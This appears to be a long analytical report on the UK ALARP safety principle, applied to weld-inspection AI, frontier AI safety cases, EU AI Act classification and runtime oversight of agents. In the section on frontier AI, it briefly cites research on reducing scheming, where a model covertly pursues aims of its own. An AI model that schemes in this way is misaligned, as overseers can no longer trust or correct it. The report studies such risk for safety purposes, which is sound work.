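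The method also favours safety in less visible ways. HSE lets analysts discount future costs by at least 3.5% a year but future health and safety benefits by no more than 1.5%. A pound of safety benefit 25 years from now therefore counts for about 1.6 times as much as a pound of cost at the same date. It also matters whether a saving is treated as a reduction in cost or as a benefit. Duty holders normally subtract savings on repairs from the cost of a measure, so a £10,000 saving justifies £10,000 of extra spending. But HSE says that savings on repairs to safety-related plant, such as equipment that treats hazardous waste, may have to count as a benefit. With D at 10, the same £10,000 then justifies £100,000 of extra spending.

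### Putting D into the threshold

The rule for single cases was to restrict whenever the expected harm of permitting, pL, was greater than the expected cost of restricting, (1 − p)B. Under ALARP, a duty holder may refuse to restrict only if the cost is more than D times the benefit. It must therefore restrict when

D × pL > (1 − p)B,

which rearranges to

p > B / (B + DL).

With L = 99B, setting D = 10 lowers the threshold from 1% to B/(991B), or about 0.1%. The firm that would have passed a weld with a 1 in 200 chance of being cracked now has to hold it.

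| Disproportion factor D | Restrict when p exceeds | Harmless cases worth stopping to catch one dangerous case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 198 |
| 3 | 0.34% | 297 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 990 |

The value of D, for which HSE has only a rule of thumb from 1987, can reverse a decision about a whole gate. The gate in the earlier example was not worth having when one case in 10,000 was dangerous, because it stopped 526 harmless cases for each dangerous one. That is still too many with D at 3, but with D at 10 the gate is required.

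B may also be smaller than a manager first estimates. HSE does not let a firm count postponed production as lost production. An oil company that pauses a platform for repairs still has the oil, so it may count only the interest on the delayed income and some extra running costs. Likewise, if holding a weld for an hour only moves the work to the afternoon, the hold costs less than an hour of output, which lowers the threshold further.

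HSE justifies the disproportion factor D partly as compensation for imprecise estimates. A team whose labels and value of L are already conservative may therefore count the same uncertainty twice when it applies a factor of 10, and the resulting gate may hold nearly everything. HSE accepts some of this double counting, since it wants conservative inputs as well as a disproportion factor.

### When the safety measure creates the danger

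So far, B has been the cost of an inspector's time or a late delivery. These are sacrifices in Asquith's sense, and D reduces their weight. But stopping something can also hurt people, and Asquith's list of money, time and trouble does not include injuries.

A safety measure can reduce one risk but create another. HSE's guidance to inspectors calls this risk transfer, and how the duty holder counts the new risk depends on whether it comes from the same hazard. For example, a fan that blows fumes out of a workshop reduces workers' exposure but increases that of passers-by. The hazard is the same, so the duty holder subtracts the added risk to the public from the benefit to workers. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for major-hazard sites, applies the same reasoning to a site that stores a chemical in drums instead of in bulk.

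In the other case, the safety measure creates a new hazard. Builders fit scaffolds with fans, which are platforms that catch falling objects before they hit pedestrians, and the scaffolders who install the fans may fall. HSE wants the builder to fit the fans and separately make the scaffolders' work as safe as is reasonably practicable. But if the risk to the scaffolders is still greater than the risk to pedestrians after the builder has properly controlled both, HSE says "the measure should not be introduced".

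ONR similarly expects nuclear plant operators to consider how a safety measure might create new risks. Its example is "spurious activation", a wrongful restriction in which a safety system operates although nothing is wrong.

HSE does not write its guidance as a formula, but one follows from it fairly directly. Let H be the injury and death caused by a wrongful restriction, in the same units as L, and let B be the remaining cost in money, time and trouble. (If stopping a case is also dangerous when the case was rightly stopped, L has to be net of that.) Subtracting the transferred risk from the benefit, the duty holder must restrict when

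D × [pL − (1 − p)H] > (1 − p)B,

or

p > (B + DH) / (B + DH + DL).

The disproportion factor D now multiplies the harm on both sides. Suppose L = 99B as before, and a wrongful restriction does a tenth as much harm to people as a wrongful permission, so that H = 9.9B. Raising D from 1 to 10 then lowers the threshold only from about 9.9% to about 9.2%, whereas D cut the threshold by a factor of ten when restriction was only expensive. The threshold never falls below H/(H + L), which is about 9.1% here, however large D becomes.

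The rule for new hazards gives nearly the same result. It compares the two dangers directly and forbids the measure if the measure creates the greater one, which again happens whenever p is below H/(H + L).

An organisation that wrongly counted the danger as "trouble" would add H to B without multiplying H by D, and would get a threshold of about 1.1%. Between 1.1% and 9.1%, its gate would stop cases where stopping did people more harm than good. Under HSE's guidance, the organisation should not have introduced such a default, however little it cost.

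This has happened with regulators' own demands, if Fingleton's account is right. Hitachi-GE wanted approval for a reactor with its spent fuel pool on the operating deck, which is normal for that type. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing a 30-centimetre lifting limit at Sizewell B, a reactor of a fundamentally different design. The alternatives they raised included a ramp that needed a 230-metre-long structure. Fingleton says the alternatives were grossly disproportionate and some would have increased risk. The original design was eventually approved, after much time and expense.

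This protection against over-caution has two gaps. First, HSE limits the weighing to risks that the legislation covers, which under the 1974 Act are risks to health, safety and welfare. Debt and lost homes, the main harms in the Dutch benefits scandal, would mostly fall outside it. Second, HSE tells inspectors not to count costs that fall on other parties, such as members of the public, so if a gate wastes an hour of each of a thousand strangers' time, that loss isn't counted.

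The other gap is that a duty holder has to consider only the risks it can control or influence. Fingleton describes a dockyard where a delay to safety work could affect safe operations at sea, and he found that nobody had a duty to keep the combined risk low. Similarly, a person whom a gate turns away may do something more dangerous elsewhere, and the gate's owner may have no legal duty to consider that risk. ALARP can therefore forbid a default that endangers people only when the owner can control or influence the danger.

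### ALARA, zero risk and the EU AI Act

People often use ALARP interchangeably with ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", which comes from radiation protection and is the usual term in the United States. Both weigh risk against cost, but they differ in how heavily they favour safety. Fingleton says that other countries do not use gross disproportion and that the international radiation protection commission refers only to "proportionate" decisions. Someone applying ALARA in that sense would set D at or near 1.

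A zero-risk duty sits at the other extreme. In the threshold formula, it means letting D grow without limit, until p has to be zero and the gate stops everything. The European Commission once argued that EU law required something close to this. It took the UK to the European Court of Justice, arguing that the relevant directive imposed an absolute duty on employers and that the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" weakened it. The court dismissed the case in 2007. Some British duties are absolute, but ALARP is not among them. HSE accepts that it could not use ALARP to block a design that a business needs in order to exist, though it says such situations are rare. British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* also argues against pursuing zero risk, because workers under extreme pressure to comply focus on paperwork and lose their sense of what the plant is doing.

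The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a test that sounds similar to ALARP. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk AI system must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, mitigate those it cannot eliminate, and give users the information they need. Any remaining risk must be acceptable in the provider's judgment.

Article 9's word "acceptable" describes how much risk is left, while ALARP concerns what else the duty holder could have done to reduce it. A maker whose system has a tiny residual risk might satisfy Article 9 but breach an ALARP duty by skipping a cheap improvement. Another maker might take every reasonably practicable step and still have a system too dangerous to sell. Article 9 is closer to HSE's regions of tolerability than to the weighing of risk against sacrifice in Edwards. It has no gross disproportion test and no equivalent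 of D, although one could read such a test into the word "acceptable".

Article 9 of the AI Act is wider than the British duty in that it covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. A provider therefore has to consider what happens to people whom the system wrongly refuses, and may have to reduce wrongful refusals that a British duty holder could ignore because they injure nobody.

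### Vagueness

Critics have complained for decades that nobody knows what "gross" means. HSE insists that the disproportion must always be gross, yet its checklist allows factors "upwards of 1", and a factor of 1 is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE replies that flexible goals need judgement and that people can settle the great majority of cases by following established good practice. A builder choosing a guard rail, for example, can follow that practice without knowing the disproportion factor, D.

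This is a fair answer for guard rails. It is weaker for new technology, which has little established practice to follow, and ONR concedes that the concept is less helpful in novel circumstances. Fingleton adds that good practice tends to become more demanding over time. Designers of one reactor added expensive air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit, and once a plant has such a feature, regulators and companies may expect it in the next one.

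The gross disproportion test may also not be good law. In 2011 Lord Mance, in the Supreme Court case *Baker v Quantum*, called it "an unjustified gloss" on a statute whose only test is what was reasonably practicable. Lawyers disagree about whether his remark binds other courts. Fingleton recommended replacing the test with one of plain proportionality, which would take account of whether a safety measure might prevent a desirable activity. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, points out that the change would apply well beyond nuclear power. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, is not a neutral observer, because it had proposed to the review a test that was the same in substance.

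The government responded in March 2026, supporting all 47 of Fingleton's recommendations, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), a commentary by barristers that also discusses how much the reforms might reduce regulatory independence. However, Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports that the government intends to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which suggests keeping the test rather than abolishing it. The choice matters for a conservative default because, if Parliament adopted plain proportionality and so set D at 1, the threshold for the welds would go back from 0.1% to 1%.

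### Pricing lives

Many people find it offensive to put £1.3 million, or any sum, on a life. The usual defence is that the figure values small reductions in risk spread over many people, not the life of an identified person. The UK Treasury argues in *Managing risks to the public* that using evidence-based values makes decisions more consistent, which means spending more on safety in some areas and less in others.

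Spending money on protection implies a price for what is protected, even if the people deciding refuse to name one. In Fingleton's example, the HS2 railway built a £100 million tunnel to shield about 300 rare bats. Even if the trains would have killed all of them, the railway spent over £300,000 per bat, a sixth of what the Treasury would spend to save a person. Probably nobody involved would have defended that ratio if they had seen it written down.

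HSE believes that society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each. A single average price does not capture this difference, and HSE wants the judgement of gross disproportion to reflect it. Using a higher D for catastrophes is one way to do that, though it gives D yet another purpose.

### The duty holder's own figures

The company that would have to pay for a safety measure also estimates the measure's cost and benefit. In the explosion example, an engineer who lowered the estimated accident rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 would save the company up to £837,000.

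HSE tells inspectors to challenge extravagant designs that inflate the cost of a measure, and to ask whether the company could do the work during a planned shutdown. It also expects the company to vary its assumptions. If an input could be wrong by a factor of 3, and the cost exceeds the permitted ratio by less than that, HSE does not find the case for refusing the measure compelling. The company can never rely on a cost-benefit analysis alone, or use one to justify bad engineering or an intolerable risk. Where the consequences of failure are high, HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* gives sound engineering more weight than arguments that failure is improbable. Section 40 puts the burden of proof on the company, so weak figures count against it.

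These checks work better on costs, which an inspector can compare with invoices, than on the probability of something that has never happened. HSE notes that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely events with the worst consequences, which are the events for which D is supposed to be highest.

Fingleton found the opposite fault in the nuclear industry. Companies there seldom quantify costs, and many would rather add another safety feature than argue with a regulator. The Atomic Weapons Establishment did argue, and saved about £94 million and nine months on a new facility by getting its earthquake protections treated proportionately. A company can use its control of the figures to avoid a precaution, but if it doesn't produce the figures that would show a precaution to be pointless, the burden of proof keeps that precaution in place.

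## Applying ALARP to an AI model

A firm that wants a neural network to read its radiographs has to estimate in advance how often the network will be wrong in use and how serious the consequences of each kind of mistake will be. Di Francesco and colleagues, who work at the Alan Turing Institute, HSE and three universities, do this for their weld network. Earlier researchers had shown that a network could sort these radiographs, but had not settled when a firm should let it.

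### The expected cost of being wrong

Their measure is *model risk*, the expected cost of acting on a model's outputs. American and British regulators have made banks manage it since the 2008 financial crash. For a weld whose true state is s, it is

R(s) = Σ Pr(o | s) × C(o, s),

where the sum runs over the network's possible outputs o, Pr(o | s) is the chance of each output, and C(o, s) is the cost of acting on it when the truth is s. Averaging R(s) over a project's mix of sound and damaged welds gives the risk for the whole project. A bad network carries no model risk if nobody acts on it. Human inspection carries a risk of the same kind, so a firm can compare the two.

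In the example, an inspector's reading costs £350. Three quarters of failures are minor, such as leaks, and cost around £50,000. The rest are major, such as ruptures, and average £240,000, so the mean cost of a failure is £97,500. Missing a lack of penetration costs that full amount, missing a crack costs half of it, and missing porosity costs a tenth of it.

| Flaw | Repair | Expected cost if missed |
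|---|---|---|
| Cracking | £1,000 | £48,750 |
| Porosity | £500 | £9,750 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,000 | £97,500 |

These sums are illustrative and low. HSE values preventing one death at £1,336,800, more than five times the average cost of a major failure in the table, so the table describes vessels that almost never kill anyone when they burst.

### 246 test images

The network classified 231 of 246 test radiographs correctly:

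| True state | Images | Classified as sound | Cracking | Porosity | Lack of penetration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 77 | 72 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Cracking | 64 | 2 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Porosity | 45 | 7 | 0 | 37 | 1 |
| Lack of penetration | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The model's true error rate on lack of penetration could be above zero even though it classified all 60 test images correctly. Di Francesco and colleagues therefore treat the true rates in each row as unknown. They start with a Dirichlet distribution (a standard way to describe uncertainty about proportions) that favours no label over another, and update it with the test results. The resulting average estimates are the same as if one imaginary image had been added to each of the four classifications in every row. The counts in the bottom row become 1, 1, 1 and 61, so the estimated chance of passing a weld with lack of penetration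 as sound is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, although this never happened in testing.

The result for this flaw depends on that 1.6%. If the network never erred, using it alone would cost £3,000 per weld, which is just the price of the repair, compared with £3,350 with an inspector. With the imaginary images included, using the network alone costs about £4,500. At these prices, the network would need about 270 faultless readings of lack of penetration, rather than 60, before automation became cheaper for such welds.

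### Which arrangement is cheapest

The arrangement in which an inspector rechecks any weld classified as cracked or lacking penetration is the *hybrid*. Its expected cost per radiograph, alongside the other two, comes out as follows:

| True state | Inspector reads all | Network alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
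| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds and the inspector is cheapest for every kind of damage, so the choice depends on how many welds are sound. If every flaw is a crack, the hybrid saves £306 on each sound weld and costs an extra £2,091 on each cracked one. The two balance when the share of sound welds is

2,091 / (2,091 + 306) = 87.2%.

Above that, the hybrid is the better choice. The break-even point is 82.4% if every flaw is porosity and about 84.5% for an equal mix of the three flaws. The porosity figure seems to contain an error, because the published costs fit 30 correctly classified porous welds instead of the 37 in the test results. With 37, the break-even point drops to about 79%.

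Only 31% of the test images showed sound welds. On a project with a similar share, the inspector should read every image. A firm can apply the network's error rates, at least roughly, to a project with a different mix of flaws, but it has to work out the best arrangement again.

Di Francesco and colleagues also ask how much more testing would be worth paying for. Their method, value of information, compares the cheapest choice on present knowledge with the choices a firm would make if it knew the error rates exactly. For 100 radiographs of welds with lack of penetration, knowing the error rates exactly would be worth up to £5,107, or about £51 per radiograph. For sound welds it would be worth nothing, because no plausible result would change the choice. Money for testing should therefore go where the results might change the decision, which is not always where the uncertainty is greatest.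 Di Francesco and colleagues propose that model risk is ALARP once further testing would cost more than it saves.

This is a useful discipline, but it isn't quite ALARP. The calculation gives a pound of failure costs the same weight as a pound of inspection costs, which sets the disproportion factor D at 1. Moving from the inspector to the hybrid saves £306 on each sound weld and about £60 on each cracked one, but adds £2,151 in expected failure costs on each cracked one. For cracks, the hybrid breaks even when 87.2% of welds are sound. Multiplying the added failure costs by D raises that share to 95.4% when D is 3, and to 98.6% when D is 10. These higher figures treat the entire failure cost as harm to people, and the true ones are lower if part of it is damaged plant. A firm with 92% sound welds could choose the hybrid on the published calculation and still breach its duty.

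### What the inspector gets to see

On the test images, the hybrid would send 124 radiographs to the inspector. The network had classified 122 of them correctly. It had misclassified a sound weld as cracked and a porous weld as lacking penetration, so the inspector would prevent two wrong repairs. But two cracked welds and seven porous ones that the network had classified as sound would go into service without anyone looking at them.

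The check also misses most of the false alarms. The network classified four other sound welds as porous, and the hybrid repairs them without human review.

In the cost table, the hybrid costs £285 more than the network alone on a cracked weld, mostly from paying an inspector to confirm cracks that the network has already found. The expected cost of failures is £2,151 in both arrangements.

So the inspector mainly saves money on repairs, which may well be worthwhile. On a project with 950 sound welds and 50 cracked ones, the hybrid would save about £32,000 compared with the network alone. But either arrangement would leave about two cracked welds in service. A manager could truthfully describe the hybrid as "AI with human oversight", but a listener could easily assume that the human was there to catch missed cracks.

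Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, note that in many applications machine learning picks out suspicious regions of an image, and a person then examines those regions and makes the final decision. The person does not examine any region the software skips.

To catch missed cracks, the inspector would have to read the welds that the network passes. On the test images, this would take 81 readings, costing £28,350, to find nine flaws with expected failure costs of £165,750. That decision is easy because the test set is full of damaged welds. On the 1,000-weld project, it would take about 858 readings to find two cracks, and a passed weld would have only a 0.26% chance of being cracked. A reading costs £350 and finding a crack saves £47,750, so reading a passed weld pays only if that chance is above 0.73%. With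 D at 3, however, the cut-off falls to 0.24%, so the firm has to read all the passed welds and loses nearly everything it hoped to save.

A cheaper compromise is to recheck only the passed welds that the network classified with the least confidence. This helps if the network tends to be less confident when it misses a crack, which a firm can test. Rechecking a random sample would catch few cracks but would let the firm estimate how often the network misses them.

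### An inspector who makes mistakes

All these figures assume an inspector who never errs. Suppose instead that the inspector misses a fixed share of cracks, independently of the network, and raises no false alarms. The costs for a cracked weld become:

| Cracks the inspector misses | Inspector reads all | Network alone | Hybrid | Chance that the hybrid passes the crack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 | 4.4% |
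| 2% | £2,305 | £3,156 | £4,340 | 6.3% |
| 10% | £6,125 | £3,156 | £7,935 | 13.8% |

The network alone does better than the inspector once the inspector misses more than about 3.8% of cracks. It is hard to say whether real inspectors miss that many. The method that Larouzee and colleagues adapted for reading radiographs starts from a generic 2% chance of a faulty diagnosis and allows a range of 0.1% to 10% for a person in reasonable control of the task.

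The hybrid passes the most cracked welds because it repairs a weld only if the network flags it and the inspector agrees. An inspector who misses 10% of cracks will also dismiss some that the network found, so the hybrid passes 13.8% of cracked welds, compared with 4.4% for the network alone and 10% for the inspector alone. On these figures, the network alone would be the cheapest arrangement until about 99% of the welds were sound. Compared with an inspector who reads everything, the hybrid gains a little, and its break-even point drops from 87.2% to 85.5%.

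The network and the inspector probably don't make errors independently, though. When Xia and colleagues had five people look for 105 simulated cracks, twice each, the results varied noticeably between inspectors but far more between cracks. Some cracks were hard for everyone to find, which may also be why six readings of the French valve weld all missed the same flaw. If the network finds the easy cracks, an inspector will seldom overrule it wrongly, and the hybrid will be better than the table suggests. But an inspector who reread the welds the network passed would find fewer of the remaining cracks, because those would be the hard ones.

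A tight crack that lies a few degrees off the X-ray beam may not show on the image at all, in which case neither a better network nor a better inspector could find it. In *Replacement of Radiography with Ultrasonics for the Nondestructive Inspection of Welds*, a review for the US nuclear regulator, Moran, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2010) concluded that radiography can detect cracks and similar flat flaws with high reliability only under favourable conditions.

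People can also notice problems that the cost table doesn't include. HSE's *Radiograph duplication and falsification* describes how an inspector spotted duplicate films during the construction of a large steam boiler, which involved hundreds of tube welds and thousands of images. Investigators then uncovered large-scale falsification. A network with four labels would presumably have classified a copied image of a good weld as sound.

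### When neither number exists

The weld calculation needs a list of what can go wrong, with a probability and a price for each item. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, lacks all three. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes this situation as "radical uncertainty", in which people cannot even conceive of all the relevant events. Ordinary probability theory assigns numbers to events that someone can state and tell apart. A developer releasing a new general-purpose model may not know what harms to look for, unlike a drug company worried about liver damage.

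According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards, as a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm. Many also judge a model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, but they choose different baselines. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a quantified severity multiplied by a quantified probability. The framework mentioned a possible harm of "millions of deaths" but gave no probability for it.

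In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine how to account for such harms in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, they write, the severity "would appear to be infinite". The product of severity and probability is then infinite too, whether the probability is one in ten or one in a billion, so the calculation gives the same result for a reckless release and a careful one. They propose using ALARP instead, under which a developer could deploy once any further safeguard failed the gross disproportion test.

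Treating a harm as infinite does not work arithmetically, because no sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm. In the threshold formula p > B / (B + DL), an infinite L reduces the threshold to zero, so the gate stops everything.

One could assign L a finite value. Eight billion lives at £2 million each, roughly the Treasury's current figure, come to £16 quadrillion, leaving out future generations. A measure that removed a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all would be worth £16 billion, or £160 billion with D at 10. If the chance were one in a billion, it would be worth £16 million, or £160 million. The answer therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure. The test runs that Kaur considered practical could not establish even a harmful-answer rate of one in 100,000, and estimating the chance of catastrophe from a rate of bad answers is harder still.

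ALARP is more useful for deciding on one safeguard at a time. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method cut *scheming*, where a model covertly pursues aims of its own, from over 10% to under 1%. Those percentages are not probabilities of disaster. Still, if a developer could add such a method with a few weeks' delay and chose not to, it would struggle to argue that the delay was grossly disproportionate. The larger the possible harm, the easier it is to show that a developer should have done more. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to cover choices made throughout a model's development as well as tests at release, so that a regulator could look for more of these omissions.

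A developer still cannot tell from this when it has done enough. Firms in older industries can usually point to established good practice, but Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI does not yet have the standards on which other industries base their safety requirements. Their reply also leaves out HSE's upper limit on risk, above which a plant cannot normally operate even if its owner has done everything reasonably practicable. A frontier model may likewise be too risky to release even after its developer has added every reasonably practicable safeguard. Feakins and colleagues say that developers, regulators and users need to decide how much remaining risk to tolerate. Until they do, ALARP can require a developer to add safeguards, but the developer cannot use it to justify releasing the model.

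## Mistakes about how much oversight a system needs

Nobody can calculate the right amount of oversight for every AI system, so regulators and companies usually sort systems into classes and attach a fixed set of duties to each. This is called *governance classification*. A system can mistakenly be put in a class with too few duties (*under-classification*) or too many (*over-classification*).

Different people notice the two mistakes. A provider whose system is in too low a class saves money and has no reason to complain, and the people affected rarely know which class the system is in. The mistake comes to light when an authority checks or somebody gets hurt. A provider whose system is in too high a class notices at once, because it pays for the extra work. (Patients who would have gained from a product that never launched don't notice either.)

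Regulators hear mostly from companies that find the rules too strict, and would probably hear from them even if the rules were too lax. Someone locked out of their own files by a computer knows the lockout is a mistake, but a company that complains about how its system was classified may know only that the duties are expensive.

### The EU AI Act

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. It can be a safety component of a product, such as a machine or medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment. Or it can serve one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including employment, education, public benefits, policing and migration. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks (Article 9) and design the system so that people can oversee it effectively.

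The list in Annex III is exhaustive, so doubt leads to fewer duties for unlisted uses. For example, a network that reads radiographs in a vessel factory would probably not be classed as high-risk by either route, because it is not a component of the vessel and weld inspection is not a listed use.

For listed uses it leads to more. The system is high-risk unless the provider can claim an exemption under Article 6(3), which has four grounds:

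- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would have providers interpret the grounds for exemption from the high-risk class narrowly. Software for visa files may scan documents, sort them into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates as a narrow procedural task, but labelling a document "less useful" goes beyond that. Showing a benefits officer the relevant law counts as preparatory, but recommending a decision on the case does not. There is no separate assessment of whether the system is dangerous,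 so a system that meets one of the grounds can be exempt even if some risk remains, and a harmless system that meets none is still classified as high-risk.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically evaluating aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. A tool that checks hiring decisions for departures from company policy might qualify under the third ground, but not if it also profiles the recruiters.

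Providers also cannot lower a system's class by adding a person to oversee it. The European Commission writes that human involvement has "no effect on the classification", because it does not change what the system is for. It matters only as evidence that the system's task is narrow or preparatory. Bauer (2026) gives a reason to welcome this strictness in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. A regulator can observe that a firm assigned and trained an overseer, but not whether the overseer would catch a mistake. Bauer cites a trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help came from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output too readily. Similarly, the weld inspector who rechecks only flagged images cannot catch cracks in the images the system fails to flag.

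Under the draft guidelines, the European Commission also treats modules that jointly influence a decision as one system, even if some would be exempt on their own. If a company markets a general-purpose system for almost any use, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough to exempt it.

The procedure is more lenient than these criteria. Providers classify their own systems, and no authority has to approve an exemption before the product goes on sale. A provider claiming an exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can demand the assessment, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the duties, but the provider's classification stands until they review it. The guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission had scheduled the final version for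 the end of 2026.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU postponed the high-risk duties before companies had to meet them. According to the National Law Review, the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start of the Annex III duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the start of the duties for products to 2 August 2028.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the classification guidelines also missed their February deadline, and that more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause. When the doubt was about how to comply rather than which class a system belonged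 in, the EU chose fewer duties for sixteen months. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The amendment also revised the definition of "safety component", which legislators thought was so unclear that it could make systems high-risk without good reason. The European Union now counts a system as serving a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems meant solely for convenience or efficiency don't count. This boundary is probably better, but it gives more weight to how providers describe their own products.

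Legislators were more careful about exempted systems. Freshfields, a law firm, reports that the Commission proposed dropping registration for providers that exempt themselves, but the proposal failed in negotiations. A simpler form of registration remains, which tells authorities about exemptions they might otherwise not know to check.

### Capability thresholds at AI companies

AI developers classify models by what the models could help someone do. Anthropic uses AI Safety Levels, and its ASL-3 protections include stronger security against theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and measures against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic activated these protections in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. It could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, as it had done for earlier models,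 though it had not concluded that the model had crossed it. Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional, and said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that the model did not need them.

OpenAI made a comparable decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity.

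These decisions reverse the burden of proof, much as section 40 does in British law. A model now needs evidence to stay in the lower class, and that evidence gets harder to produce as models improve. Kaur's calculations suggest that ordinary testing cannot rule out sufficiently rare harms. Without better tests, most capable models may end up in the upper class, and the classification would no longer distinguish between them.

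The precaution was a small burden because the higher class still allowed release. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and releasing it without protection would then cause 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 50. If safeguards would prevent that harm but waste 10 units when the model turns out not to need them, the expected waste is 9.5, so the developer should add them. If the only available precaution were to withhold the model, wasting 100 units when it turns out to be safe, the expected waste would be 95. That exceeds the expected harm, so the same doubt would not justify withholding the model. How readily a developer should choose the higher class when in doubt therefore depends on what that class requires.

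If a developer applies a stricter safety level whenever it can't rule out the need for one, the result depends on which levels it can rule out. In May 2025 Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4 for Claude Opus 4, and without that finding the same reasoning would have moved the model up from ASL-3. A company that sets its own thresholds also decides what evidence is enough to rule out a level.

### Tan's procedure for engineering work

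An engineering firm can classify in finer detail, because it can divide a project into pieces. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, sets out a procedure for doing so:

1. Engineers divide the work into units, each small enough for one kind of oversight to suit all of it, and state what its result must satisfy.
2. If an established, validated tool already does the job and AI would add nothing worthwhile, they keep the tool. If AI cannot usefully contribute, or the rules forbid it, the unit goes ahead without AI.
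3. If AI may help but its output may not become the finished result, an authorised person produces the result and uses the AI's material only as labelled advice.
4. If AI output may become the result, the engineers look for a way to check it. Their first choice is a verifier, a program that tests each output against an approved, precise version of the requirement. Their second is a statistical gate calibrated on examples with trusted labels. If neither exists, an authorised person must accept or reject each output.
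5. They check that they have adequate evidence for everything the arrangement relies on, such as the verifier's soundness or the reviewer's authority. If anything is missing, they mark the unit "not ready" and continue with the existing non-AI process.

A planned verifier does not count in step 4. The engineers may record automatic checking as a target, but a person makes the decision until the verifier works. A statistical gate requires many similar cases. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the outputs it accepts are wrong, the firm needs 299 accepted outputs with no errors. For 0.1%, it needs 2,995. A one-off design doesn't have that many similar cases, so the firm can't use a statistical gate for it.

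Tan tried the procedure on a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, divided into 17 units. The procedure allowed AI output through on an automatic check alone in only one unit. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that generated the part's geometry, and the result passed all 23 checks at the first attempt. Of the other units, six kept established tools and ten relied on human judgement.

The calculated stress in one part of the structure was 246.5 megapascals, about half the permitted 469. But the result changed by 26% between a coarser and a finer version of the calculation, and the rules set beforehand allowed only 5%. The evaluation therefore withheld a pass and left the question to an engineer. Tan designed the study, served as the engineer, and ran it once, so it shows that someone can follow the procedure but not that doing so prevents accidents.

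Dividing the work can also hide a problem. The European Commission combines linked modules because each may look harmless alone. Tan separates them, then asks for evidence that together they cover the whole requirement, because nobody checks a part that no module covers.

Returning to the non-AI process is a conservative default. Tan justifies it as a way to avoid claiming assurance that the evidence does not support, without assuming that people do better. Finding out whether the old process is any safer requires a separate comparison.

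### Blocking an action when any check fails

The amount of oversight can also change during a task. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a *runtime assurance contract*, a set of rules that adjusts what an AI agent may do as the evidence changes. Before a consequential action, the system runs every mandatory check that applies, such as whether the action is within agreed limits, whether the information behind it is fresh, and whether a qualified reviewer can respond in time. Each check returns pass, fail or unknown, and the agent may act only if all of them pass. Otherwise it must try again, switch to another component, ask a person, wait or stop. If it needs a reviewer and none is available, it must wait or stop.

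For example, an agent preparing a medication order from an out-of-date list would have to refresh the list and then get a clinician's approval. If the list changed again before the order went out, the approval would lapse.

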